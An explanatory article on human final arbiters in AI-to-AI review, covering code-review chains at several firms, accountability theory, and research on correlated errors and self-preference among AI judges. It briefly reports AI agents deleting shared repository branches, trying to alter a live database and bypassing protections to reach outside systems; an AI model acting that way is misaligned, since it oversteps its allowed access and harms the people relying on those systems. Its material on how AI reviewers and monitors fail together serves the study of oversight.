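# Human arbitration as the final accountability layer in AI-to-AI review

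## What is AI-to-AI review, and where does the human come in?

In AI-to-AI review, one AI system checks, scores or blocks the work of another. The best-documented cases come from software development, where coding agents (AI programs that write and edit computer code) propose changes and other AI systems examine them before they take effect. A person usually approves the work, settles disagreements about it or answers for it when something goes wrong. There is dispute over whether a person is needed and whether people do the job well. The same questions come up in medicine, arbitration, patent examination, hiring and war, when a person is asked to approve a machine's judgment.

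Programmers reviewed each other's code long before AI wrote code. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) argues that this worked because senior engineers happened to read code faster than junior engineers could write it. An agent now produces a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph, so reading has become the slow step. Many teams have handed part of the reading to AI, but they disagree about how far to go. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) describe the two extremes in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. StrongDM, a software company, tells its agents that people must not review the code. Guidelines from Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, and OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, require human review of every change.

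### One change, from request to merge

Suppose an online shop loses sales because temporary technical faults make some card payments fail. A developer asks a coding agent to make the checkout retry failed payments. The agent edits the payment code, runs the existing tests and opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can read and comment on before it joins the shared code. This agent is the generator, the AI system whose work is under review.

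A second AI system reviews the pull request and comments that a retry will charge the customer twice if the first payment went through and only the confirmation was lost. The generator then attaches a unique label to each payment so that the bank can recognise a repeat, and the second system raises no further objection. A third system estimates how likely the change is to cause trouble and gives it a high score because it touches payment code. The second and third systems are AI reviewers, meaning AI systems that judge the generator's work.

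The shop has a rule that any change above a certain score goes from the AI reviewers to a person. This is called escalation, and here the change goes to the engineer who looks after payments. She reads the change, the comment and the fix. She may also ask something that neither AI reviewer raised, such as whether the shop should retry a card at all when the customer might already have paid another way. Reviewers now spend more of their time on questions like this. When Newman and colleagues asked developers whether their reviewing had shifted towards design and intent, 71% agreed and 14% disagreed.

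The engineer then merges the change into the shared code or rejects it. She is the final arbiter, meaning that her decision ends the review and can overrule any earlier decision by an AI system. If she had to approve whatever the AI reviewers passed, she would not be the final arbiter.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a similar chain that Meta runs. An agent writes routine changes, such as the removal of dead code. Fixed rules hold back some of them, such as changes to code covered by financial-reporting law. A risk model, which Meta (2025) built on its language model Llama, predicts whether a change will cause an incident in the live product. Another language model then examines the code. It passes a change only if every part falls into a listed safe category and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. A change that fails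 any of these steps goes to a person.

When Adams and colleagues wrote, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged about 331,000 of them. Engineers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate of other changes. That is encouraging, but RADAR selects low-risk changes, so the comparison cannot show what a human reviewer would have added.

LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, asked 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe about such chains for a 2026 report. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. And 45% named review capacity, the hours of competent human attention available for review, as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

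CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells an AI code review product that promises to relieve a shortage of human reviewers. In the 47% figure, an organisation that lets agents check a few trivial changes counts the same as one that lets them check everything. And 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges, so most of these organisations seem to use AI review in addition to human review. Other figures suggest that the practice is widespread, though they come from two firms that also sell such tools. Osmani cites a count from GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform, that more than one in five reviews there involves an agent, and OpenAI has an AI system review every pull request made inside the company.

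### Five places for a person

A person can join the chain at five places. What they can prevent depends mainly on whether they see a case before the decision takes effect, and on who or what picks the cases they see.

In the most familiar arrangement, a person approves every item. At Anthropic, a team of AI agents inspects nearly every pull request, but *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes approval as "still a human call". The company's course material, *AI in the PR review loop*, explains that AI findings neither approve nor block a change on their own, and that a designated owner of the code must agree before the change can merge. This is the only arrangement in which every bad change reaches a person who could refuse it. That person can stop errors that all the AI reviewers missed, provided that they recognise them and have time to look, but there is a limit to how many items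 anyone can read in a day.

Even so, approval at the merge cannot prevent harm that the generator does while it is still working. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one agent that deleted branches of a shared code repository after misinterpreting an instruction, and another that tried to alter a live database.

When people decide only the escalated cases, they save their attention for changes that appear to need it. Vercel, a web-hosting company, has a language model label each change in its largest repository as high or low risk. Changes to payments, security or login systems count as high risk and need a person's approval, as do changes that touch 100 files or more. Low-risk changes can merge without a reviewer, but people still chose to review 43% of them, according to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. Escalation can also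 depend on how often an AI's actions are blocked. In one mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier blocks dangerous actions, and the system turns to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in total.

A person in this position can do nothing about a case that never reaches them. Vercel's classifier labels 92% of security changes high risk, which leaves about one in twelve labeled low risk, although a separate rule sends changes in certain protected files to a person whatever the label. The person can also miss a problem in a case that does reach them. During Vercel's trial, one change caused an incident and had to be reverted, even though the classifier had flagged it as high risk and a person had reviewed and approved it.

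Meta adds a variant in which an agent's change that passes all the automated checks merges after a set period unless a person rejects it. Nothing ensures that anyone looks at the change during that time.

A person who hears appeals sees a case because somebody objected to the outcome. At Meta, a human author whose change has passed automated review can still send it back for human review. Vercel puts a link marked "Incorrect?" on every risk assessment. Staff look at each complaint and add confirmed mistakes to the classifier's test set, so complaints mainly affect future cases. Appeals work best against wrongful refusals, because the person refused knows about the decision and has a reason to complain. They work badly against wrongful approvals, since the people who know about an approval may have no reason to object. The developer who wanted the payment retry has no motive to contest its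 acceptance, and the customers it might charge twice do not know the pull request exists.

Auditing a sample afterwards can reveal that an AI reviewer is too lenient about some kind of change and so prevent the next error of that kind, but any error the audit finds is already live. Small samples also tend to miss rare errors. If one change in a thousand is harmful, an auditor who reads 100 at random and recognises every harmful change she sees has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%, chance of finding any. She would have to read about 2,300 for a 90% chance.

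Good results call for the same caution. Vercel found no reversals among 671 changes that skipped review, but it calculated that this result is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.6%. At roughly 230 such changes a week, a 0.6% rate would mean more than one reversal a week.

Finally, a person can be responsible for the system without reviewing individual cases. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that started with three engineers and merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months, all written by agents. Team members may review changes but do not have to. They set priorities, write acceptance criteria and build the automated checks. The agents review one another's work, often merge it themselves, and escalate to a person only when a case calls for judgment.

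An owner can rule out whole classes of error and halt the process. Before its trial began, Vercel set conditions for ending it, including a reversal rate more than three times the usual 1.7%. But an owner cannot stop a particular bad change that satisfies all the rules, and unless the case reaches them, it has no final arbiter. Lopopolo acknowledges that having so few barriers to merging would be irresponsible where agents produce less, and that the results depend on heavy investment in one codebase. The product was also an internal test version, so mistakes did less harm than double-charging customers would.

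Organisations often fill several of these positions at once, with different people. But a person can hold any of the five and add nothing. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led to a different decision. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention from approving many requests in a row. Nominal review is review that is recorded but could not have changed the outcome, as when the payments engineer signs off a change that nobody would have let her refuse.

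### What accountability means

People often justify the human's role by saying that someone must be accountable, but the word is loose in ordinary use. In 2007 the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined it more narrowly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, as a relationship in which an actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

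Suppose the payments engineer merged the change, and some weeks later customers find double charges. The bank discards the payment labels after a day, and some retries ran on the second day. The head of engineering calls a meeting and asks the engineer why she approved the change. The engineer is the actor and the head of engineering is the forum. If she can face nothing worse than a polite conversation, Bovens would not call this accountability, because the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely supplying information. The consequences need not be formal, or even occur, and praise and damage to a reputation both count. A complete log of the AI reviewers' comments would not be accountability either, because transparency gives a forum material to work with but does not oblige anyone to answer.

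Causal responsibility instead concerns who or what brought about the outcome. In the shop's case, the generator wrote the faulty retry, one AI reviewer accepted the label as a fix, the engineer merged it, and a manager had chosen the tests. An outsider can hardly tell who contributed what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can avoid this problem by treating the organisation as the actor and holding the whole shop to account. Legal liability is narrower still. It is exposure to a court order to pay compensation or accept a penalty, and the shop may owe its customers refunds even if nobody asks the engineer to explain herself. Bovens counts courts as one kind of forum, alongside elected bodies, auditors, professional peers and interest groups.

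Oversight, by contrast, is work that people do on a running system. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as deliberate human activity to reduce an AI system's risks by monitoring the system and intervening where necessary. They distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, such as the engineer's decision to merge, from systemic oversight, in which people study many outputs and redesign the system. Accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct, although people who expect questions later may take more care now. Oversight and accountability can each exist without the other. A technician may watch the shop's error rates and pause the agents without having to justify it, while a manager may have to answer for changes she never saw. The most serious mismatch, according to Gaube and colleagues, is giving people responsibility for harm without the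 means to prevent it, which creates an illusion of human control.

An AI reviewer can produce an explanation on request, but it has no job, licence or money to lose. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) concludes that an AI system cannot be held accountable in any meaningful organisational or legal sense, and proposes that every AI output have a named human owner. The proposal has not yet been tested in the field, but practitioners want something similar. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and found that their willingness to review an AI-written change depended partly on whether an identifiable person would own it after the merge. The paper also cites an analysis which found that 74% of 118 popular open-source projects with AI policies required human involvement.

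There is less agreement on which human should be accountable. LeadDev asked its respondents who is accountable for how code behaves when one AI agent writes it, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Kerner reports that 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% the person who approved it. At the shop, the developer requested the retries and the engineer approved them.

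## Why should a person have the last word?

Four arguments support giving a person the last word. Only a person can answer for a decision. Without a person, perhaps nobody is responsible for it. People deserve a decision from someone who can understand their case. A person can set a rule aside when it produces an absurd result. These arguments imply different requirements for the final arbiter, and not all of them require a human decision in every case.

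Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine reasons why a lawmaker might put a person into an automated decision. The person may correct errors, take over when the system fails, give reasons, protect the dignity of those affected, or take responsibility. They may also show that somebody did something about the risk, slow the system down, keep a job that would otherwise disappear, or help users deal with the machine. The three law professors disagree about how far to trust algorithms, and they take no side on whether a person should decide. They complain that policymakers rarely specify which of these roles the person is there to fill.

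Suppose an unemployment agency uses one AI system to look for fraudulent claims and a second to check its findings. A caseworker must approve each finding before the agency stops anyone's payments. She has the last word for a different reason under each of the four arguments.

### Someone to question and punish

According to the argument from accountability, an agency should stop a claimant's payments only if somebody is accountable for the decision. An AI system has nothing to lose and cannot be accountable, so the accountable party must be a person. Therefore a person must make the decision.

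The agency can retrain or retire an AI reviewer, which may prevent the next error. But this repairs a tool rather than punishing anyone, and the claimant who could not pay her rent still has nobody to question.

The last step of the argument is weak, because a person can be required to answer for a decision without being required to make it. A minister answers to parliament for decisions that officials made without telling her, and a hospital pays damages for a surgeon's mistake. The argument also needs the premise that whoever answers for a decision should have made it. This premise has some merit, since a caseworker can explain a judgment she formed herself better than one she inherited.

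Crootof and colleagues accept that a person may fairly bear responsibility if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Their example is a physician who receives a recommendation from software and is free to disregard it. A caseworker who has ninety seconds per file and sees only the AI reviewer's conclusion lacks the time and the information. Her signature would give the agency someone to punish without protecting the claimant.

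### The responsibility gap

A related argument, made by the philosopher Andreas Matthias in *The responsibility gap* (2004), is that without a person in the decision, nobody is responsible for it. People hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can foresee and control what it does. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither of them could foresee, so blaming them would be unjust. The machine cannot bear blame either. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for what they do in these cases.

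Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that a just war requires someone who can fairly be blamed for wrongful deaths. The programmers may have warned that the weapon was unpredictable, the commanding officer did not choose the target, and nobody can punish a robot that cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon in war would be unethical.

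A final arbiter seems to close the gap because she sees each output before it takes effect. The caseworker does not have to predict what the AI system will conclude about a claimant, since the finding is in front of her, but she must be able to assess it. If the finding rests on a pattern across thousands of claims that she cannot inspect, she is in no better position than Matthias's operator, and her approval does not close the gap.

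The gap may also be narrower than Matthias thought. In *Data protection and privacy risks* (January 2026), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, concedes that developers and users of AI agents lack full control over how the agents behave. But they still control whether to deploy the agents and how much risk to tolerate. An agency that lets an unpredictable system stop people's income has taken a risk comparable to that of a dangerous dog's owner, who may have to pay for a bite she did not foresee.

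This reply works well for compensation but less well for the kind of blame that concerned Sparrow, because taking a risk that turns out badly is different from deciding to kill a particular person. The responsibility gap is therefore a stronger reason for a human decision in war than in code review, where people mostly want a repair, a refund and an explanation after a failure.

### The moral crumple zone

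Giving a person the last word can also misplace responsibility. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the people who designed, bought and deployed it.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009 the aircraft was crossing the Atlantic at night when ice blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected and left two co-pilots in control. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall alarm sounded but fell silent when the measured speed dropped so low that the computer rejected the readings. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the alarm started again.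 All 228 people on board died.

French investigators found that the co-pilots had no training in flying manually at high altitude, though public accounts dwelt on the pilots' mistakes. Automation had taken over the ordinary flying, and the pilots got control back when it was hardest to use. They could probably still have saved the aircraft by lowering the nose early enough. But blaming only pilot error would have left the training, the sensors and the alarm unchanged. An AI review system that sends people only the strangest cases could put them in a similar position.

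Crootof and colleagues describe a case in which the operator had even less information. The captain of the destroyer USS John McCain chose to run a new, error-prone navigation system in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and allowed crew members at different stations to transfer the steering without realising it. The indicator showing which station had control was too small for the helmsmen to notice. In August 2017 the ship turned unexpectedly and hit another vessel, killing ten sailors. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

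The captain had formal authority over the system, but he did not know what his choice did. A reviewer who clicks "approve" without knowing which checks the AI reviewers skipped is in a similar position, and hers may be the only human name in the record. According to Crootof and colleagues, American judges regularly assign liability for robot accidents to the person in the loop rather than to those who built or deployed the robot.

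Blame does not always stay with the operator. After two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed, early explanations blamed the pilots, but investigators found a design flaw in the automated flight controls and learned that Boeing had misled the aviation regulator about them. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. An organisation can therefore still be held to account when a human operator is involved, but the operator is easy to blame first, and an inquiry with less money and public attention may look no further.

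### A decision from someone who can understand

The third argument is that when a decision is serious, the claimant deserves one that responds to what they have to say. To respond properly, the decision-maker must understand it, including what it means to lose an income or a home. AI systems do not understand this, so a person should decide.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) defend a version of this view, arguing that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not yet ready to handle and may never be. They add that automated decisions tend to rely on what can be counted and leave out the rest, which changes the nature of the decision. This second argument is weaker now that language models can read a claimant's letter and reply to each point in it. That ability has not weakened the first argument, because a fluent reply does not show that the system understands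 what is at stake for her.

Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak form of the argument from dignity. In the strong form, a human decision is more respectful simply because a human makes it. Evidence about error rates cannot refute this, but a caseworker who signs a stack of findings without opening them would satisfy it, and few claimants would feel respected by her. In the weak form, the person matters because she does something useful, such as listening, weighing individual circumstances or letting the claimant contest the decision. This form is more persuasive, but it depends on whether she does these things.

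Involving a person can also make people more willing to accept a decision. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which people saw decisions as less legitimate when AI played a larger part in them. It mattered far more to them whether somebody had gathered the data for that particular decision or a third party had compiled it. But a person can make a decision look legitimate without improving it, by inventing reasons afterwards for the machine's conclusion.

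The argument applies only when the decision is about someone. When an AI agent removes unused code from a company's internal tool, for example, nobody has a case to make or is treated with indignity if no human reads the change.

### The case for a better machine

The legal scholar Aziz Huq rejects a general right to a human decision. In his 2020 article *A Right to a Human Decision*, he examines the possible justifications for such a right and finds each inadequate, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. He would instead support a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

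The case against giving a person the last word is strongest when the machine is more accurate. If AI reviewers would wrongly stop payments in 2% of 10,000 cases and caseworkers would do so in 5%, then letting caseworkers decide would mean that 300 more households wrongly lose their income. Those households might reasonably ask why they should lose it for the sake of a principle that is supposed to protect them, and it would not be much of an answer to say that a person made the mistake.

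Human appeals can also add errors. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq imagines wealthy parents who contest low grades that their children deserved. Suppose a machine grades 1,000 students and gets 50 wrong. If human reviewers correct 10 of those grades but wrongly raise 30 that were right, 70 grades are now wrong. Huq therefore wants review to look beyond individual cases to the tool's overall performance, and he proposes a right to be judged by a "well-calibrated instrument".

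A tool is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match the outcomes. For example, about 80% of the claims it rates 80% likely to be fraudulent should turn out to be fraudulent. A court or an auditor can measure calibration, but not "human dignity". But if an agency stops payments on all those claims, about one in five of the people it cuts off will be innocent, and they can be left with no way to prove it even when the tool is perfectly calibrated. Calibration also doesn't determine whether 80% is enough to take away someone's income. A person or an institution has to choose how many innocent claimants the agency may harm for each fraud it stops.

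Huq argues that review should extend beyond individual cases, not that it should ignore them. His argument refutes the claim that a human decision is always better for the person it concerns. It is compatible with allowing appeals to a person, provided that somebody checks whether the appeals remove more errors than they add.

### When the rule misfires

The fourth argument is that rules have exceptions. Every rule or model will be applied to cases that its designers did not expect, and in some of them the prescribed result will plainly be wrong. A person should be able to overrule a system that only applies the rule, because a person can recognise the error and depart from the rule, which the system cannot do.

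Crootof and colleagues give the example of medical software that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that the patient can receive a blood transfusion if necessary. That assumption is sensible for most patients, but not for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions or a patient in a clinic that has no blood. A physician who knows the circumstances can adjust the estimate or choose another treatment.

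Michigan's unemployment agency showed what can happen when no person checks a system's decisions. Its MIDAS system flagged people for fraud and sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked. If they did not reply, the system charged them with fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

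The comparison supports human review, although people may have reviewed different kinds of cases, so we can't attribute the whole difference to their review. Nearly half of the accusations they reviewed were still false, which shows how many errors human reviewers can leave uncorrected. Much of the harm came from a decision to treat silence as an admission of guilt, which somebody could have changed once for everyone instead of correcting each claimant's case separately.

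Exceptions also have drawbacks. Crootof and colleagues warn that if people adjust every recommendation to individual circumstances, the system no longer treats similar cases alike, and an accurate algorithm may become less accurate. A caseworker who makes an exception for one claimant should be able to explain why the next did not get one.

AI reviewers can send a case to a person when they detect that a rule fits it badly, but the most troublesome exceptions are those that look ordinary in the data. For example, if a patient's religion makes her an exception but isn't in her record, nothing in the data would prompt the software to escalate her case.

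When people make exceptions, they also help rules to change. In *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, Crootof (2019) worries that translating law into code could make the law harder to develop. The paper describes a planned Estonian system that would decide contract claims of up to €7,000 and allow an appeal to a human judge. Estonia's justice ministry later said it had no such project, but the design still illustrates the risk. If few people appealed, judges would rarely see the cases that might have persuaded them to change the law.

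### One person, several jobs

These arguments can lead to conflicting review designs. Policymakers often miss this because they assume they can simply add together the separate strengths of people and machines. Crootof and colleagues call this assumption the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Adding a person changes the whole system, and a person who does one job well may be badly placed to do another.

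If the agency wants the caseworker to catch errors, it might hide the AI system's conclusion and the claimant's name until the caseworker has formed her own view. That could keep her from judging with prejudice or simply agreeing with the machine. But a claimant who wants someone to listen to her needs to talk with a person who knows who she is.

If the agency mainly wants someone to answer for its decisions, it might choose a senior manager who can explain them to a court and lose her job over them, but she will have little time for individual files. Ten junior caseworkers with half an hour for each file would probably catch more errors, but they couldn't change the policy that caused them.

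The slowness of human review creates another conflict. Crootof and colleagues note that regulators could require human approval of individual trades to reduce the dangers of high-frequency trading. The delay would be useful there even if the person never found a mistake. It would be harmful if a person had to approve an urgent repair to a failing system.

A person's involvement can make decisions more acceptable, which may keep a bad system running. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requirements for human oversight often legitimise faulty algorithms without fixing them. If claimants trust an agency because a caseworker signs every letter, they may be slower to demand that it replace the system behind the letters. Green proposes shifting the burden from individual overseers to institutions.

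### Should the organisation answer instead?

The organisation chooses the AI system, sets the error rate it will tolerate, decides how many reviewers to hire and keeps the savings. It can usually pay more compensation than any employee. On this view, the organisation should answer for the outcome, whether or not a person approved the individual decision.

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, thought retaining overall accountability was more important than keeping a human in the loop. In February, members of an advisory group had told the Bank that human involvement might come under strain as firms moved AI agents from back-office work to dealings with the market (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence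 Consortium minutes*, 2026).

In a June speech about AI agents that trade and make payments, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden was more direct, saying that relying on a human in the loop for every action was "unlikely to be realistic" (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). She suggested that finance may need more sophisticated governance and accountability, and raised the possibility of controls that could halt trading across a whole market. Her claim about human involvement concerns feasibility and does not show that human approval has no value where there is time for it.

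These institutions have not abandoned human oversight either. In June the FSB (2026) proposed 12 practices to help the boards and senior managers of financial firms adopt AI responsibly. A summary by the law firm Orrick, *Financial Stability Board publishes report on 'sound' AI practices for financial institutions* (2026), lists human oversight among them, alongside board oversight and accountability frameworks. The FSB put the practices out for consultation and described them as a menu from which firms could choose.

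The ICO holds organisations responsible for how their AI agents use personal information. It rejects the idea that an agent could be a legal entity, even if organisations try to blame one for their errors. In October 2026 it questioned several AI companies after reports that agents had bypassed protections and reached outside systems. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that the agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

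Holding the organisation accountable removes one reason to have a person decide every case. If a company must explain and pay for whatever its agents do, accountability in Bovens's sense does not require an engineer to approve each change. This arrangement could also weaken the moral crumple zone, because the company would gain less by blaming the engineer.

An organisation can act only through people. Somebody has to decide whether the AI reviewers are good enough to use, which errors are tolerable and when to withdraw the system, and somebody has to explain those choices. The human decision moves from the individual case to the design of the process, where one mistake can affect thousands of cases. The organisation still has to settle which person is accountable. BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) argues that AI exposes a gap in the accountability of senior managers at financial firms, and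 that recent findings from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority did little to clarify what it expects.

Organisational accountability does much less for someone whose case the system got wrong. Compensation may reach the claimant after she has lost her home, and a board that reviews monthly error rates will not hear why her case was unusual. An organisation might also find it cheaper to pay for occasional mistakes than to employ people to prevent them. A responsible company and a good process may be enough for the online shop, which can refund a double charge, but not when the harm is hard to reverse and the person affected knows something the system does not.

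The ICO says that organisations remain responsible for their agents, and that people can still contest important automated decisions and ask for a human to intervene. But it doubts whether organisations will be able to monitor a growing number of agents effectively, and suggests they may need AI agents to supervise other agents.

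## Can AI reviewers check each other without a person?

If a company runs more AI agents than people can watch, the obvious remedy is to have other agents watch them. This is already common on GitHub. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) found 248,641 pull requests written by an AI agent and reviewed by an AI system, or 8.8% of the agent-written pull requests they could identify. In 208,145 of them, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. The dataset records only AI reviews, so people may also have reviewed some of these pull requests.

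### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose the online shop's agents produce 10,000 changes, 500 (5%) of which are faulty. An AI reviewer misses 20% of faults, so 100 faulty changes get past it. The shop adds a second AI reviewer that also misses 20% of faults. If the two reviewers' misses are independent, the second misses 20 of those 100, or 0.2% of all changes.

But the faults that reach the second reviewer are the ones the first reviewer missed, not a random selection, and a similar system may miss them for the same reason. If the second reviewer misses 70 of the 100, then 0.7% of all changes pass with a fault. Its miss rate across all 500 faults can still be 20%, because it may miss only 30 of the 400 that the first reviewer caught. Testing each reviewer separately would therefore not reveal the problem.

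The shop needs to know the conditional catch rate, the share of errors missed by earlier reviewers that the next reviewer finds. It is 80% if the misses are independent, but 30% if the second reviewer misses 70 of the 100 errors the first one missed. Errors are correlated when two systems make mistakes on the same cases more often than independence would predict. If each reviewer misses a share m of all errors, and φ is the correlation between their misses, the second reviewer misses m + φ(1 − m) of what the first missed. With m at 20%, the second reviewer misses 70% of those errors when φ is 0.625.

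A person who looks only at what the AI reviewers flag cannot catch the problems those reviewers miss. Kerner reports that 74% of LeadDev's respondents always or usually have a person verify such flags, but this check only removes false alarms.

### How often models fail together

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

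The 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it cannot replace the 70% in the shop's calculation. Shared errors matter because a reviewer that would have made the same mistake will mark it as correct. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the grader.

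Good models often agree simply because they are often right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions if their errors are independent. To correct for this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement), where expected agreement is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. They had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Across 130 models, mistakes became more alike as capability rose.

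Those models are now old, but later ones show the same pattern. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which Kohli calculates makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

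At a correlation of 0.39, the shop's second reviewer would miss about half of the faults the first missed, and 0.5% of changes would pass with a fault. An overlap of 70% is pessimistic by this measure, although the most similar pair in Kohli's panel came close to it, with a correlation of 0.60. However, code review is a different task from the one Kohli's panel did. People also disagree about many of Kohli's sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

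Adding more AI reviewers doesn't help with faults that all of them miss. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, compared with about 2% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Neither a vote among these models nor a rule for picking which one to trust could have scored above 94.8%. Because only 17 problems were involved, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The limit is less strict for a reviewer, which can reject a wrong answer without knowing the right one.

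It is harder to say how much of this comes from similarity between the models. Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that "excess" agreement depends on the baseline a researcher chooses for independence, and on the models and questions they compare. If some faults are hard to see, even unrelated reviewers will miss them together. The shop loses the same money either way, but a less similar reviewer helps only when similarity caused the miss.

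People may make more varied mistakes than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, while earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. But the human figures only compare people with one another, and a person who joins a chain of AI reviewers needs to make different mistakes from the AI.

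### A preference for familiar output

AI judges also tend to favour their own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank each medical AI judge gave its own answers with the rank outside judges gave them. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

AI judges may favor answers from their own model family because the text is familiar to them. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 judgments from four older families of open models. Answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, token by token, as other text, and adjusting for predictability shrank the measured effect by 61%. If familiarity is the cause, removing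 names from the answers will not reduce the bias much.

Self-preference bias varies between models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports it in every image-and-text model tested, but it was relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and low in GPT-4o. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured their own families, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own. A team would have to measure the bias for the particular generator and reviewer it plans to combine.

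Most of this research measures which answer a judge prefers, whereas a code reviewer must decide whether to accept a single piece of work. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of decision with six small models that answer questions about medical images. The models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. When the researchers mixed in wrong answers from the other models and hid which model had produced each one, each model's odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the error was its own. Today's leading code reviewers are much stronger, so the 71% figure is weak evidence of how they would perform. The leniency towards a model's own errors is more worrying for the many teams whose coding product reviews its own work.

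### How much the newest reviewers catch

Shen, Zhang and Wang (*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, 2026) gave three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models 90 agent-written changes to Django, a widely used web framework, to review. All 90 had passed a benchmark's standard tests, but 55 were faulty according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. Since the standard tests had missed these faults, the share that the models caught is close to a conditional catch rate, meaning the rate at which a reviewer catches faults that an earlier check missed.

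Opus 5.5, the strongest of the three, caught 33% of the faulty changes at low effort, 53% at medium and 55% at high. It wrongly rejected only 2 of the 35 correct changes at each setting. When the researchers repeated 20 of the high-effort reviews, no verdict changed, so a second copy of the same reviewer would have added nothing in those cases. However, a sample this small is compatible with up to 16% of verdicts changing. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose product relies on this kind of review.

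*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports more favourable results from 1,800 review tasks. The best AI reviewer, which ran on Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging and 64.2% of those they found only afterwards. The later bugs had escaped whatever checks the projects used, so an AI reviewer that finds nearly two-thirds of them is useful. The benchmark cannot include bugs that nobody has found yet.

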